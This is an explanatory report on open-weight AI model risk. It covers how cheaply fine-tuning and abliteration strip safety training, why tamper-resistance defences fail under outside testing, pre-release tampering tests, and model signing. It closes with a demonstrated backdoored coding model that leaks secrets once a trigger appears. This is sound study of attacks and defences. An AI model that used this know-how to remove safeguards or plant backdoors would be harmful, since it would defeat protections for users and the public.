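A hosting provider's checks on fine-tuning don't apply to someone who has downloaded the weights and changes them on a rented computer. The change also costs very little, and researchers have removed the safeguards from some models for a few dollars. Most other critical assets are more expensive to use once obtained. A company that obtains a rival's chip design, for example, still needs a factory to make the chip, whereas a model's weights are already the finished product.

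### The compute ratio

Engineers estimate the computation needed to train a model as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

The table applies this to a model with 70 billion parameters. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, which uses general text. The last two columns assume a processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second and rents for $2 an hour.

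| Stage | Tokens | Operations | Time on one processor | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 266 years | $4.7 million |
| Fine-tuning | 10 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 12 hours | $23 |

The ratio is 200,000 to 1. It depends only on how many tokens each stage uses, because the number of parameters cancels out. If the developer pretrains on 20 trillion tokens instead, the ratio rises to two million to 1. Training an adapter takes even less compute than the formula gives, because it doesn't require calculating adjustments for the base weights.

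Memory is often a bigger obstacle than the number of operations. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) reports that ordinary fine-tuning of a 65-billion-parameter model takes more than 780 gigabytes of processor memory, or about ten large AI processors of that period. With an adapter and a compressed base model, one processor is enough. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) puts the requirement for a 70-billion-parameter model at 70 to 80 gigabytes when each parameter is stored in eight bits.

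### From $200 to a few dollars

Meta put considerable effort into making Llama 2-Chat safe before releasing it in July 2023. *Llama 2* (2023) describes three kinds of safety training: showing the model examples of safe answers, using human feedback with a separate model that scored safety, and training the model to answer as if a safety instruction were always present. Within months, Lermen and colleagues had undone this training, and so had Gade, Lermen and colleagues in *BadLlama* (2023). Volkov then did the same to Llama 3.

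| Model | Cost | Hardware or time | Effect on safeguards | Effect on general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 13B (2023) | Under $200 | Tens of hours | Safety training effectively undone | Retained |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B (2023) | Under $200 | One processor | Refusals fell from 95% to 0.6% | MMLU exam score rose from 62% to 63% |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | Under $0.50 | One processor, 5 minutes | Far fewer refusals | Little change |
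| Llama 3 70B (2024) | Under $2.50 | One processor, 45 minutes | Far fewer refusals | Little change |

The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat refused 744 of 783 harmful requests before fine-tuning and five afterward. A person read all the answers to check the automatic count. The fine-tuned model also refused few requests to reproduce copyrighted text, although the training examples had not covered copyright.

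Fine-tuning the weights was also more effective than prompting alone. On another test, the original Llama 2-Chat models still refused 35–55% of harmful requests when the prompt included a simple trick. With the same trick, the fine-tuned 7- and 70-billion-parameter models refused none.

The fall from $200 to $2.50 overstates the progress, because Lermen and colleagues included the cost of producing training examples and Volkov reused existing ones. Volkov's main safety measure also counts any attempt to answer a harmful request, even if the answer is useless, and he judged the quality of the answers only by eye. The low cost is still credible. At the speed assumed above, 45 minutes allows training on about 640,000 tokens, so the estimate of ten million tokens is generous.

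### Results on newer models

Later safety training hasn't stopped fine-tuning from removing safeguards. *Illusory Safety* (2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that fine-tuning removed the safeguards from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with no loss of answer quality. OpenAI trained its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, to stop refusing unsafe requests in order to find out what an attacker could do with it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that this additional stage of training brought refusals close to 0%, and that the model kept its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

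Removing safeguards can take very little training data. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that training on a single harmful request could be enough to undo a model's safety training. The result held for 15 models, according to SC Media's *Single prompt can undermine AI safety, Microsoft researchers find*. In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used only harmless examples to substantially lower the safety scores of 16 models, including closed ones from the Gemini and GPT families.

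An attacker can also skip training and edit the weights directly, which is called abliteration. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on Llama 3 models. Fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Direct editing had almost no effect on quality and needed less computation.

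Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. Abliteration may not work equally well for every model or subject. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, 2026) studied refusals of cybersecurity requests and sorted models into three tiers by how susceptible they were to abliteration.

### Removing refusals and adding knowledge

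Removing refusals is cheap because the model already has the knowledge it refuses to share. Dombrowski and colleagues tested this by measuring knowledge and willingness to answer separately. They measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions on subjects related to biological weapons, which even a safety-trained model will normally answer because the questions themselves are harmless. They measured willingness with openly dangerous requests.

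Across the Llama 3 family, accuracy ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest, and removing safeguards barely changed it. Compliance with dangerous requests rose from under 5% in most cases to as much as 95%. Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied accuracy by compliance to estimate "effective dangerous capabilities". If compliance rises from 5% to 95%, the estimate rises from 0.03 to 0.52 for the smallest model and from 0.04 to 0.81 for the largest. The largest model therefore looks almost as safe as the smallest until its safeguards are removed, when it becomes much more dangerous.

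This estimate is crude. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing gets 25% right, and a compliant model that knows nothing would still score about 0.24. Picking the right answer is also much easier than guiding someone through laboratory work. The finding that knowledge survives is firmer, because it doesn't depend on multiplying the scores.

An attacker has to do more to add an ability the model lacks than to remove its refusals. After removing refusals from gpt-oss, OpenAI gave it separate training to increase the possible harm, using web browsing for biology and hacking exercises in a simulated computer environment for cybersecurity. This training requires suitable tasks, working software and a way to score the results, which take far more expertise to prepare than a short list of examples.

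Knowledge is expensive to add for a similar reason. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, from trillions of tokens. By the formula above, an attacker who wanted to teach the 70-billion-parameter model a new specialism from ten billion tokens of text would need 4.2 × 10²¹ operations. This would cost about $23,000, a thousand times as much as the fine-tuning in the table. That is still a modest sum, but ten billion tokens is roughly 75,000 books, and few dangerous specialisms have that much published text. A smaller collection might teach the model part of the subject.

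A developer could make tampering harder by keeping dangerous material out of the pretraining data. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that this filtering can resist harmful fine-tuning more than ten times as well as defences added after training. Fine-tuning on a few dozen examples can defeat those later defences within minutes.

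### The hardware barrier for the largest models

Most of these experiments used models that fit on one processor or a small group. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning requires computing power and expertise, which is a real barrier for the largest models.

Dombrowski and colleagues ran into this hardware limit. On their eight H100 processors, their software could remove safeguards only from models of up to about 300 billion parameters. They did fine-tune the 405-billion-parameter Llama, but they had to write separate code and use a compressed copy, and they couldn't use their other method, direct editing, on it.

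Kimi K3 is much larger. Its 1.56 terabytes of weights would fill 20 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and training would need more memory still. If newer processors rent for $5 an hour each, 32 of them cost about $27,000 for a week. The attacker would also need engineers who can keep a training run going across several machines. That is too much for most hobbyists, but the rental is a small part of the $1 million that RAND assumes a crime syndicate can spend on one operation.

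A given level of ability also requires less hardware over time. Volkov points out that the 65-billion-parameter version of the first Llama, released in February 2023, scored about 68 on MMLU. By April 2024, Microsoft's Phi-3 matched that score with 3.8 billion parameters. If this trend continues, an ability that only a well-funded group can modify today may be within reach of someone with a laptop in a year or two.

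Only one group has to remove a model's safeguards, because it can then share the altered copy with everyone. A driver can cheaply disable a car's speed limiter, but somebody has to repeat the job on every car. Volkov's adapter for Llama 3 took up less than 100 megabytes, and anyone with the original model could add it.

The barrier that Tse and colleagues describe limits who can make the first modified copy of a model much more than it limits who can use it. Users of a very large modified model would need the hardware to run it, unless someone ran it for them. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes a commercial service that commissioned a modified version of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and sells access to uncensored models from $0.20 per million input tokens. Its customers need no special hardware or skill. The Mistral model is far smaller than Kimi K3, but a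 service could spread the cost of a larger model over many customers in the same way.

### How many modified models there are

10a Labs, a research company, searched Hugging Face for models whose makers had deliberately removed safeguards. For January 2024 to early March 2026, it found 12,182 model pages: 3,471 original modified models, 8,164 compressed copies of them and 547 merges. Each original had 2.4 compressed copies on average, usually made by someone other than its maker. *Learning From the Best* (2026) counts 2,669,509 public model pages in total on 28 February 2026, so about one page in 220 was for a modified model.

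The number of models with their safeguards removed grew faster after an automated tool came out in late 2025. Making one had required some knowledge of a model's internal workings, but the tool reduced the job to a single command. Output rose from about 89 original models a month to 338, and the number of people or groups making them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

Most of this activity involves models much smaller than frontier models. About 41% of the pages were for models with three to eight billion parameters, which can run on a laptop or a gaming computer. This supports Tse and colleagues' view of the hardware barrier. The modified models also don't always comply with unsafe requests. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which such models answered 74.1% of them, well below the best laboratory results.

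Download counts are harder to interpret. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. But 20 million of those were for Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model that had no refusals to remove. People download base models for many innocent reasons, so the average is a poor measure of demand for models with their safeguards removed. The paper's broader definition of "uncensored" also helps explain why its count is almost as high as 10a Labs' count a year later.

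People commonly download models that someone else has modified. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), fine-tuned models account for 21% of downloads on Hugging Face, and models with additional pretraining for another 16%. Someone looking for a model with its safeguards removed uses the same site and software as someone looking for a better translator.

10a Labs also found 1,643 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models. It classified 411 of them as explicitly malicious, including tools for hacking and fraud. The rest could have had legitimate uses. The number of new projects began to rise in mid-2025, before the automated tool appeared, while the models were becoming easier to install. Convenience may therefore matter more to misuse than the number of models available. One AI model made all these classifications and no human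 checked them, so the totals are approximate.

Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

### Safeguards after a theft

Volkov needed only access to the weights to remove the safeguards, and a thief has that too. The developer applies the hosted version's filters and account bans on its own servers, so a stolen model has only the safeguards trained into it.

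The chance that a thief ends up with an unrestricted model is

P(unrestricted copy) = P(theft) × P(removal after theft)

Suppose the chance of theft over some period is 10% and the chance that the thief can remove the safeguards is 95%. The chance that both happen is 9.5%. Safety training that lowers the chance of removal to 80% would reduce this to 8%, while halving the chance of theft would reduce it to 4.75%. As long as removal is nearly certain, a developer gains far more from preventing theft than from training the model to refuse more firmly.

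A thief may still be unable to run a very large model. This could stop an employee acting alone, though not one who sells or publishes the weights. It won't stop a state agency, which can afford the hardware and the engineers.

Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make removal burdensome. Even a much higher cost would do little to deter the most capable thieves. If removal cost $100,000 instead of $200, most hobbyists would give up, but $100,000 is only 1% of the $10 million that RAND assumes for a routine operation by a leading state agency.

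## Testing safeguards before publishing weights

A developer that publishes weights can expect strangers to remove the safeguards, often for a few dollars, and it can't take the model back. Before publishing, it can still test what the model does after tampering and, if the result is bad, retrain the model, delay its release or offer it only as a hosted service.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the dominant methods for evaluating models before release: benchmarks, expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour) and uplift trials (which measure how much a model helps people with a task). If testers use these methods only on the finished model, its refusals can hide its capabilities. Testers also need to evaluate an altered copy, because an attacker will work with one.

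### The procedure

A tampering test has five steps:

1. Choose the attacker's budget, including money, data and expertise.
2. Tamper with a copy of the model within that budget, trying several methods and keeping the most harmful result.
3. Measure both harmful capability and general ability. A model that no longer refuses but can no longer reason is of little use to an attacker.
4. Compare the altered copy with what people can already obtain.
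5. Decide whether to publish the weights, offer more limited access or hold the model back.

The first step largely determines how useful the result is. Tse and colleagues sort attackers into four groups, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. A test limited to what a hobbyist could do would miss the copies that the strongest group can make and re-release, which hobbyists may later download.

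Tse and colleagues consider worst-case testing under harmful fine-tuning necessary before an open release. They also want developers to test again after any material change, such as new training data or new tools for the model. Even a thorough test shows only what one team could get the model to do, and a more skilled team might get it to do more.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published an unusually detailed test of this kind when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues assumed an attacker who had skilled staff, good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not build an equally good model from scratch. That budget lies between RAND's figures for a crime syndicate and a routine state operation.

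The team removed the refusals from gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, and trained it further in biology and hacking with OpenAI's own software. They then compared the results with three unmodified open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate the most an attacker might get by tricking the hosted model. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High" capability, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

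| Test of the altered gpt-oss | Against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten practical knowledge in biology | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory protocols | Worse | Better than the others |
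| Four outside biology tests, on average | Similar | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
| Professional hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |

The released model scored about zero on the long-answer test because it refused to answer. After tampering, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web browsing. Neither helped much with hacking, since the original model had never refused the hacking tests and browsing rarely turned up anything useful. In five simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional puzzles. Someone searching public code for flaws could tolerate that many failures, but on a live system the failures would probably attract attention.

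*OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered models did not reach High capability in either field. The results contributed to the company's decision to publish the weights.

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open-weight models they compared it with, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. Where another model still matched the fine-tuned gpt-oss, the evidence that gpt-oss added little is fairly strong. The test is weaker evidence about the most harm gpt-oss could do. The researchers used small training sets and simple tools, and they didn't repeat pretraining with the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out. A patient attacker might use more data and better tools, and might repeat pretraining with that material.

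### Who else has run such a test

Casper and colleagues looked for similar tests in the documentation of the most downloaded language model from each of ten organisations, all released between January and October 2025. They also checked several image and video generators commonly used for deepfakes. Only gpt-oss came with a tampering test, and to their knowledge no other frontier open-weight model had one. None of the documents mentioned tamper-resistant training or a staged release. The documents for six of the ten language models mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in only a few sentences. Casper and colleagues caution that a developer may use a method without reporting it.

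Gpt-oss is no longer the only model found to have had such a test. Thinking Machines, an American company founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, released the open-weight model Inkling on 15 July 2026, according to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026). The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal evaluations, tests by four outside organisations and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case capabilities. NVIDIA, which also distributes Inkling, says the testing covered versions with suppressed refusals. Thinking Machines concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

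Inkling had 975 billion parameters and was the strongest American open-weight model at its release, though it trailed the best Chinese ones, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, a 975B parameter model*. With Inkling, at least two developers have now reported a worst-case fine-tuning test before release.

Some developers also publish in stages, which gives testers more time. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI first let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then opened wider access through a hosted service, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Thinking Machines describes a similar plan in *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). It offered the model through its own service on 5 November and planned to release the weights a week later, once outside testing was complete.

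### How the main defences work

If a model fails a tampering test, the developer can try to make its safeguards harder to remove. Two of the best-known methods change the finished model, and a third changes what the model learns during its original training.

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) trains a model against simulated attacks. At each round, the developer fine-tunes a temporary copy on harmful examples for several steps and measures how harmful the copy has become. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage next time. In simplified form, training tries to minimise

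average harm after the simulated attacks + λ × loss of ordinary ability

where λ sets how much weight ordinary ability gets. The aim is to find weights from which harmful fine-tuning can't easily recover the dangerous behaviour. But the developer has to choose which attacks to simulate, and Casper and colleagues point out that methods of this kind each train against only a narrow class of them.

SEAM takes a different approach and makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model. A gradient is the direction of change in the weights that increases a model's error fastest, so each training step moves the weights the opposite way. Let h be the gradient for harmful examples and b the gradient for ordinary ones. A small step of harmful fine-tuning, of size η, changes the model's error on ordinary tasks by about

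−η × |h| × |b| × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point in similar directions, cos θ is positive and ordinary error falls. SEAM trains the model until they point in opposing directions, which makes cos θ negative, so each harmful step makes the model worse at everything else. An attacker would end up with a willing but incompetent model. The trap works only if the attacker uses gradients, however, and some attacks don't.

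Data filtering removes dangerous material before pretraining, leaving less knowledge for an attacker to recover. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered out text about biological hazards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) and the UK AI Security Institute both report that this gave a more than tenfold gain in resistance over later defences. The filter used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, according to Casper and colleagues, though it also removed many harmless documents. Tse and colleagues report that studies of filtering have found no loss of performance on unrelated tasks.

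Filtering has to be thorough. OpenAI reused an existing filter for gpt-oss and roughly halved the share of several biology datasets in the training data. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction, and found no clear difference in biology. This may be because half of a large collection is still enough to learn from.

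Filtering training data also works better for some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that removing a whole scientific field can give lasting protection, while filtering for toxic language or a narrow scientific topic does not. Filtering is especially difficult for hacking because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

A model that never learned a subject can still use documents about it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered model could answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a textbook or paper containing the answers. An attacker could also connect the model to a search engine. The model may search badly, since people who know a field find better sources than people who don't, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. Some methods for making a trained model forget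 a subject also stopped it from using supplied documents, but tampering with the weights restored that ability.

### What outside testers found

Developers of defences often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. In the attacks by other researchers that Casper and colleagues found, the same kinds of defences withstood several hundred steps at most.

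Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to make such comparisons fairer. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. The tampering ranged from harmless fine-tuning that accidentally weakens safeguards to deliberate attacks on the weights or on the model's internal activity. For each attack on each model, they tried 40 sets of training settings. They kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, by no more than a tenth. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which rates an answer from 0 to 1 by how fully it complies and how specific and convincing it is.

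Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Without the limit on how much ability a model could lose, the most harmful-looking version of Qwen3-8B scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%, so its answers would probably have been of little practical use. Early tests gave no evidence that larger models resist attacks better. Harmful fine-tuning raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter model to 0.86 and that of a 70-billion-parameter model to 0.93.

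The published TAR model lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with ordinary Llama 3, but it did much worse on MMLU-Pro. It scored about 18% before anyone attacked it, against about 45% for the undefended model. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, the average score under deliberate attack fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on one of them and didn't improve on the other two.

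A defence can also look excellent when tested against a weak attack. The team tuned Booster, another method that trains against simulated attacks, to resist an attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. Against that attack, it cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, every version of Booster the team tried scored at least 0.82.

TamperBench mostly used fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested whether an attacker needed to fine-tune. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B with TAR and SEAM, then tried two simpler attacks, direct editing (abliteration) and supplying the opening words of a compliant answer. The table gives the share of harmful requests that produced a harmful answer before and after direct editing.

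| Set of harmful requests | Ordinary model | With SEAM | With TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

Supplying the opening words had a much smaller effect and never took either defended model above 27%. Direct editing alone defeated SEAM because it involves no harmful training steps, so it never triggers the damage that SEAM prepares.

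TAR appears much stronger in these figures, but Kuo and colleagues also report less favourable ones. Another of their tables gives 77% instead of 33% for what they describe as the same search on HarmBench. In a later comparison of several defences, direct editing succeeded against TAR on 83% of BeaverTails requests. The model again lost much of its ability with TAR, scoring 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model and 63.0% for SEAM.

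The main results also count a request as successful if any of 96 variants of the edit worked, which assumes a persistent attacker. With a single variant chosen in advance, the success rate on BeaverTails was 58% against SEAM and 6% against TAR. An attacker who has the weights can try all 96, so the higher figures are the right ones for deciding whether to publish.

SEAM did little even against fine-tuning, the attack it was meant to stop. Harmful fine-tuning succeeded on 73.4% of requests with SEAM, compared with 76.6% with no defence and 50.4% with TAR. Kuo and colleagues then added their own defence, which simulates direct editing during training. Combined with TAR, it brought the success rate down to 43% for fine-tuning and 67% for direct editing. This is progress, but not enough to justify publishing a dangerous model.

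All of these defences leave the knowledge in the model and are meant to keep people from reaching it. Neither study tested data filtering, which has the best evidence so far but has been through fewer adversarial tests.

### Sealed chips and copied files

Banks store their most important encryption keys in sealed devices, some of which erase the keys if a sensor detects that someone has opened the case. A thief may therefore get only one attempt per device. A protected AI accelerator could guard the key to encrypted weights in the same way.

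A published weight file can't limit an attacker's attempts, because the attacker can copy it before starting and replace any copy that an attempt ruins. SEAM is meant to make a file destroy itself, but it can destroy only the copy under attack. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. After 300 attempts, the chance that at least one has worked is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. An attacker would need 300 sealed devices to make that many attempts on hardware, but only more computing time to make them on a file. The attacker can also work in private for years and try methods that nobody had invented when the developer ran its tests.

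A developer can recover some of the chip's advantage by withholding part of the model. In a split deployment, the user's machine runs some layers and the developer's server runs the rest. Casper and colleagues warn that an attacker might reconstruct the missing layers, and that the constant communication slows the model down. They also discuss tying a model to approved hardware, and publishing it in an encrypted form that needs the developer's help to run. Current methods for computing on encrypted data can handle models with only tens of millions of parameters, far too few for a frontier model. Users can't run the whole model independently under any of these arrangements, so none is an open-weight release in the usual sense, but they could serve as a stage before one.

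### Added risk and accumulated risk

Since no defence reliably survives tampering, the decision to publish often depends on what the model adds to those already available. If anyone can download an equally capable model, withholding a new one deprives honest users and barely hinders attackers. OpenAI gave this comparison more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases because it could not meaningfully intervene after publishing the weights. Tse and colleagues use a similar comparison to decide how much testing a model needs. They assign the most intensive tests to open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter measures to those well behind.

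How much risk a release adds depends on which models it is compared with. Other open-weight models are the fairest comparison, since an attacker can alter them in the same way. Matching a closed model is a weaker justification for release because the closed model's provider can still block requests and ban users. Models with equal scores may also differ in how easy they are to misuse. Thinking Machines considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make a harmful capability easier to use, even if it provided no new knowledge.

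Repeated small additions can still produce a large increase. If every developer may publish a model that scores up to three points above the best existing one on a test of dangerous capability, the best score could rise by 30 points after ten releases, even if every developer follows the rule. Imprecise measurement makes this worse. Wallace and colleagues note that the uncertainty on some of their tests is several points wide, so a three-point increase might not be visible.

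The baseline set by open-weight models can rise quickly, at least in general ability. According to The Decoder, Inkling scored 41 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, three points above the previous American open-weight leader and 17 above gpt-oss, which was less than a year old. The index doesn't measure dangerous capability.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend considering absolute risk as well. A developer could set a fixed limit on dangerous capability, whatever others have published, and compare each new model with a baseline from a fixed date as well as with the latest rival. If a less careful competitor has already passed the limit, the careful developer gives up a release and prevents little immediate harm, but it keeps its own model from becoming the baseline that justifies a further increase in dangerous capability. Tse and colleagues argue that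 the acceptable level depends partly on how well society can withstand misuse, so better defences against hacking or disease could justify raising the limit.

### Judging a claim of tamper resistance

Suppose a developer announces that its model withstands 10,000 steps of harmful fine-tuning. If each step uses eight examples of 500 tokens, the attack uses 40 million tokens and would cost roughly $90 at the prices assumed earlier for a 70-billion-parameter model. The number of steps is therefore weak evidence of who could afford to break the safeguard, and no evidence of how it holds up against other attacks. Anyone deciding whether to rely on such a claim should ask the following questions.

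| Question | What a convincing answer includes |
|---|---|
| How varied were the attacks? | Fine-tuning with many different settings, direct editing, attacks on internal activity, merging and compression, alone and in combination; for filtered models, documents and web search as well |
| What was the attacker's budget? | Money, data and expert time, matched to the strongest attacker the developer is worried about |
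| Did the attackers adapt? | Outside testers who had the full weights, knew how the defence worked and could change their methods after each failure |
| How much ability remained? | General test scores before the defence, after the defence and after the attack, plus evidence that honest users can still fine-tune the model |

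## Identifying original and modified copies

Many people copy and modify published models, so the name on a download page is weak evidence of what a file contains. Hugging Face has a field for the base model, but uploaders may leave it empty, and nobody verifies what they enter. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the models there document no parent. Anyone who receives a model file therefore needs provenance, meaning evidence of where the file came from and how people have changed it.

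### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. The common SHA-256 function produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given SHA-256 hash, so two people can check whether their terabyte files are identical by comparing the 64-character hashes.

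A hash doesn't identify the publisher. An attacker who replaces a model on a download page can also replace the hash listed beside it. A digital signature solves this with a pair of keys. The publisher signs the model with a secret private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, launched software for signing models in April 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, set out the file format two months later. Signing and checking a model works as follows:

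1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens).
2. It lists all the hashes in one document, the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the signature as a separate file, leaving the model itself unchanged.
4. The recipient decides whose signature to accept and checks that the signature on the manifest is valid.
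5. The recipient's software hashes the files on disk and compares them with the manifest. A single mismatch means the check fails.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), advises recipients to check a model right after downloading it and again just before loading it, since somebody could alter the files in between. The first check should come before anyone opens the model because Pickle, a format still used for model files, can run hidden code as soon as a user loads the file.

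A thief who steals a long-lived private key can sign malicious models in the publisher's name. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids such keys. The signer logs in with an existing account, and the service issues a certificate that expires within minutes, then records the signature in a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* demonstrates how the recipient checks the signature against a claimed identity and the company that vouches for it. A publisher can also search the log for signatures in its name that it did not make.

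NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. CoSAI describes NGC as the first major model site to do this.

### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists the parts in a manufactured product or the components in a software program. A bill of materials for a model would record its base model, its training data and each later change, with hashes that identify the exact versions the maker used. SPDX, an international standard for software bills of materials, is one possible format. C2PA, a standard best known for recording the origin of photographs and video, also has *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, which covers signed credentials for models and training data.

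CoSAI expects organisations to first sign files, then link each derivative's signature to its parent's, and finally publish detailed records that a company can check automatically against its own rules, such as a ban on certain training data. The OpenSSF format of June 2025 had a place for such details but did not yet support them.

A signature ties such a record to a named author but doesn't make the record true. A recipient who discovers a false entry knows from the signature whom to stop trusting.

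### One model in four versions

Suppose a hospital wants a particular open-weight model, and its publisher has signed the release. The hospital might receive any of the following.

| What the hospital receives | Check against the publisher's signature | What the hospital learns |
|---|---|---|
| The original release | Passes | These are the files the publisher signed |
| The release with one weight changed from 0.0132 to 0.0133 | Fails | The files differ from the original |
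| An honest medical fine-tune, unsigned | Fails | The files differ from the original |
| The same fine-tune, signed by its maker, with the parent's hash in the record | Fails, but passes against the maker's signature | The maker vouches for these files and names a parent |

The check fails for any modified copy, whether the change is hostile or useful. NVIDIA's compressed version of Kimi K3, for example, would fail when checked against Moonshot AI's original files. An honest maker therefore has to sign the derivative as a new model. The hospital can then confirm that the named parent is genuine by matching its hash to the publisher's signed manifest. But unless the hospital compares the weights, it has to trust the maker's claim that the derivative came from that parent.

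A fine-tuned model is easier to check when it is distributed as an adapter, a small file used alongside the base model. The base model's files stay unchanged and still pass verification, so a hospital using the model only has to decide whether it trusts the adapter's maker.

### Backdoors in models that pass their tests

A valid signature does not prove that a model is safe. CoSAI states that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. A dishonest maker can sign a dangerous model, and a publisher can unknowingly sign one that an insider altered after training. CoSAI therefore recommends signing a model when training ends and again at publication.

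Three demonstrations in autumn 2026 involved backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. In *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, the security company ProjectDiscovery modified small models from Alibaba's Qwen family using only a public dataset and a rented processor, at almost no cost. Its 7-billion-parameter version worked normally inside OpenAI's coding tool Codex until the trigger appeared, then sent out the project's passwords and keys. Abliterated models are an obvious place to hide a backdoor because people download them without checking them, but any edited model could contain one. Schneier (2026) commented in *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models* that AI systems are open to every supply-chain attack that affects ordinary software.

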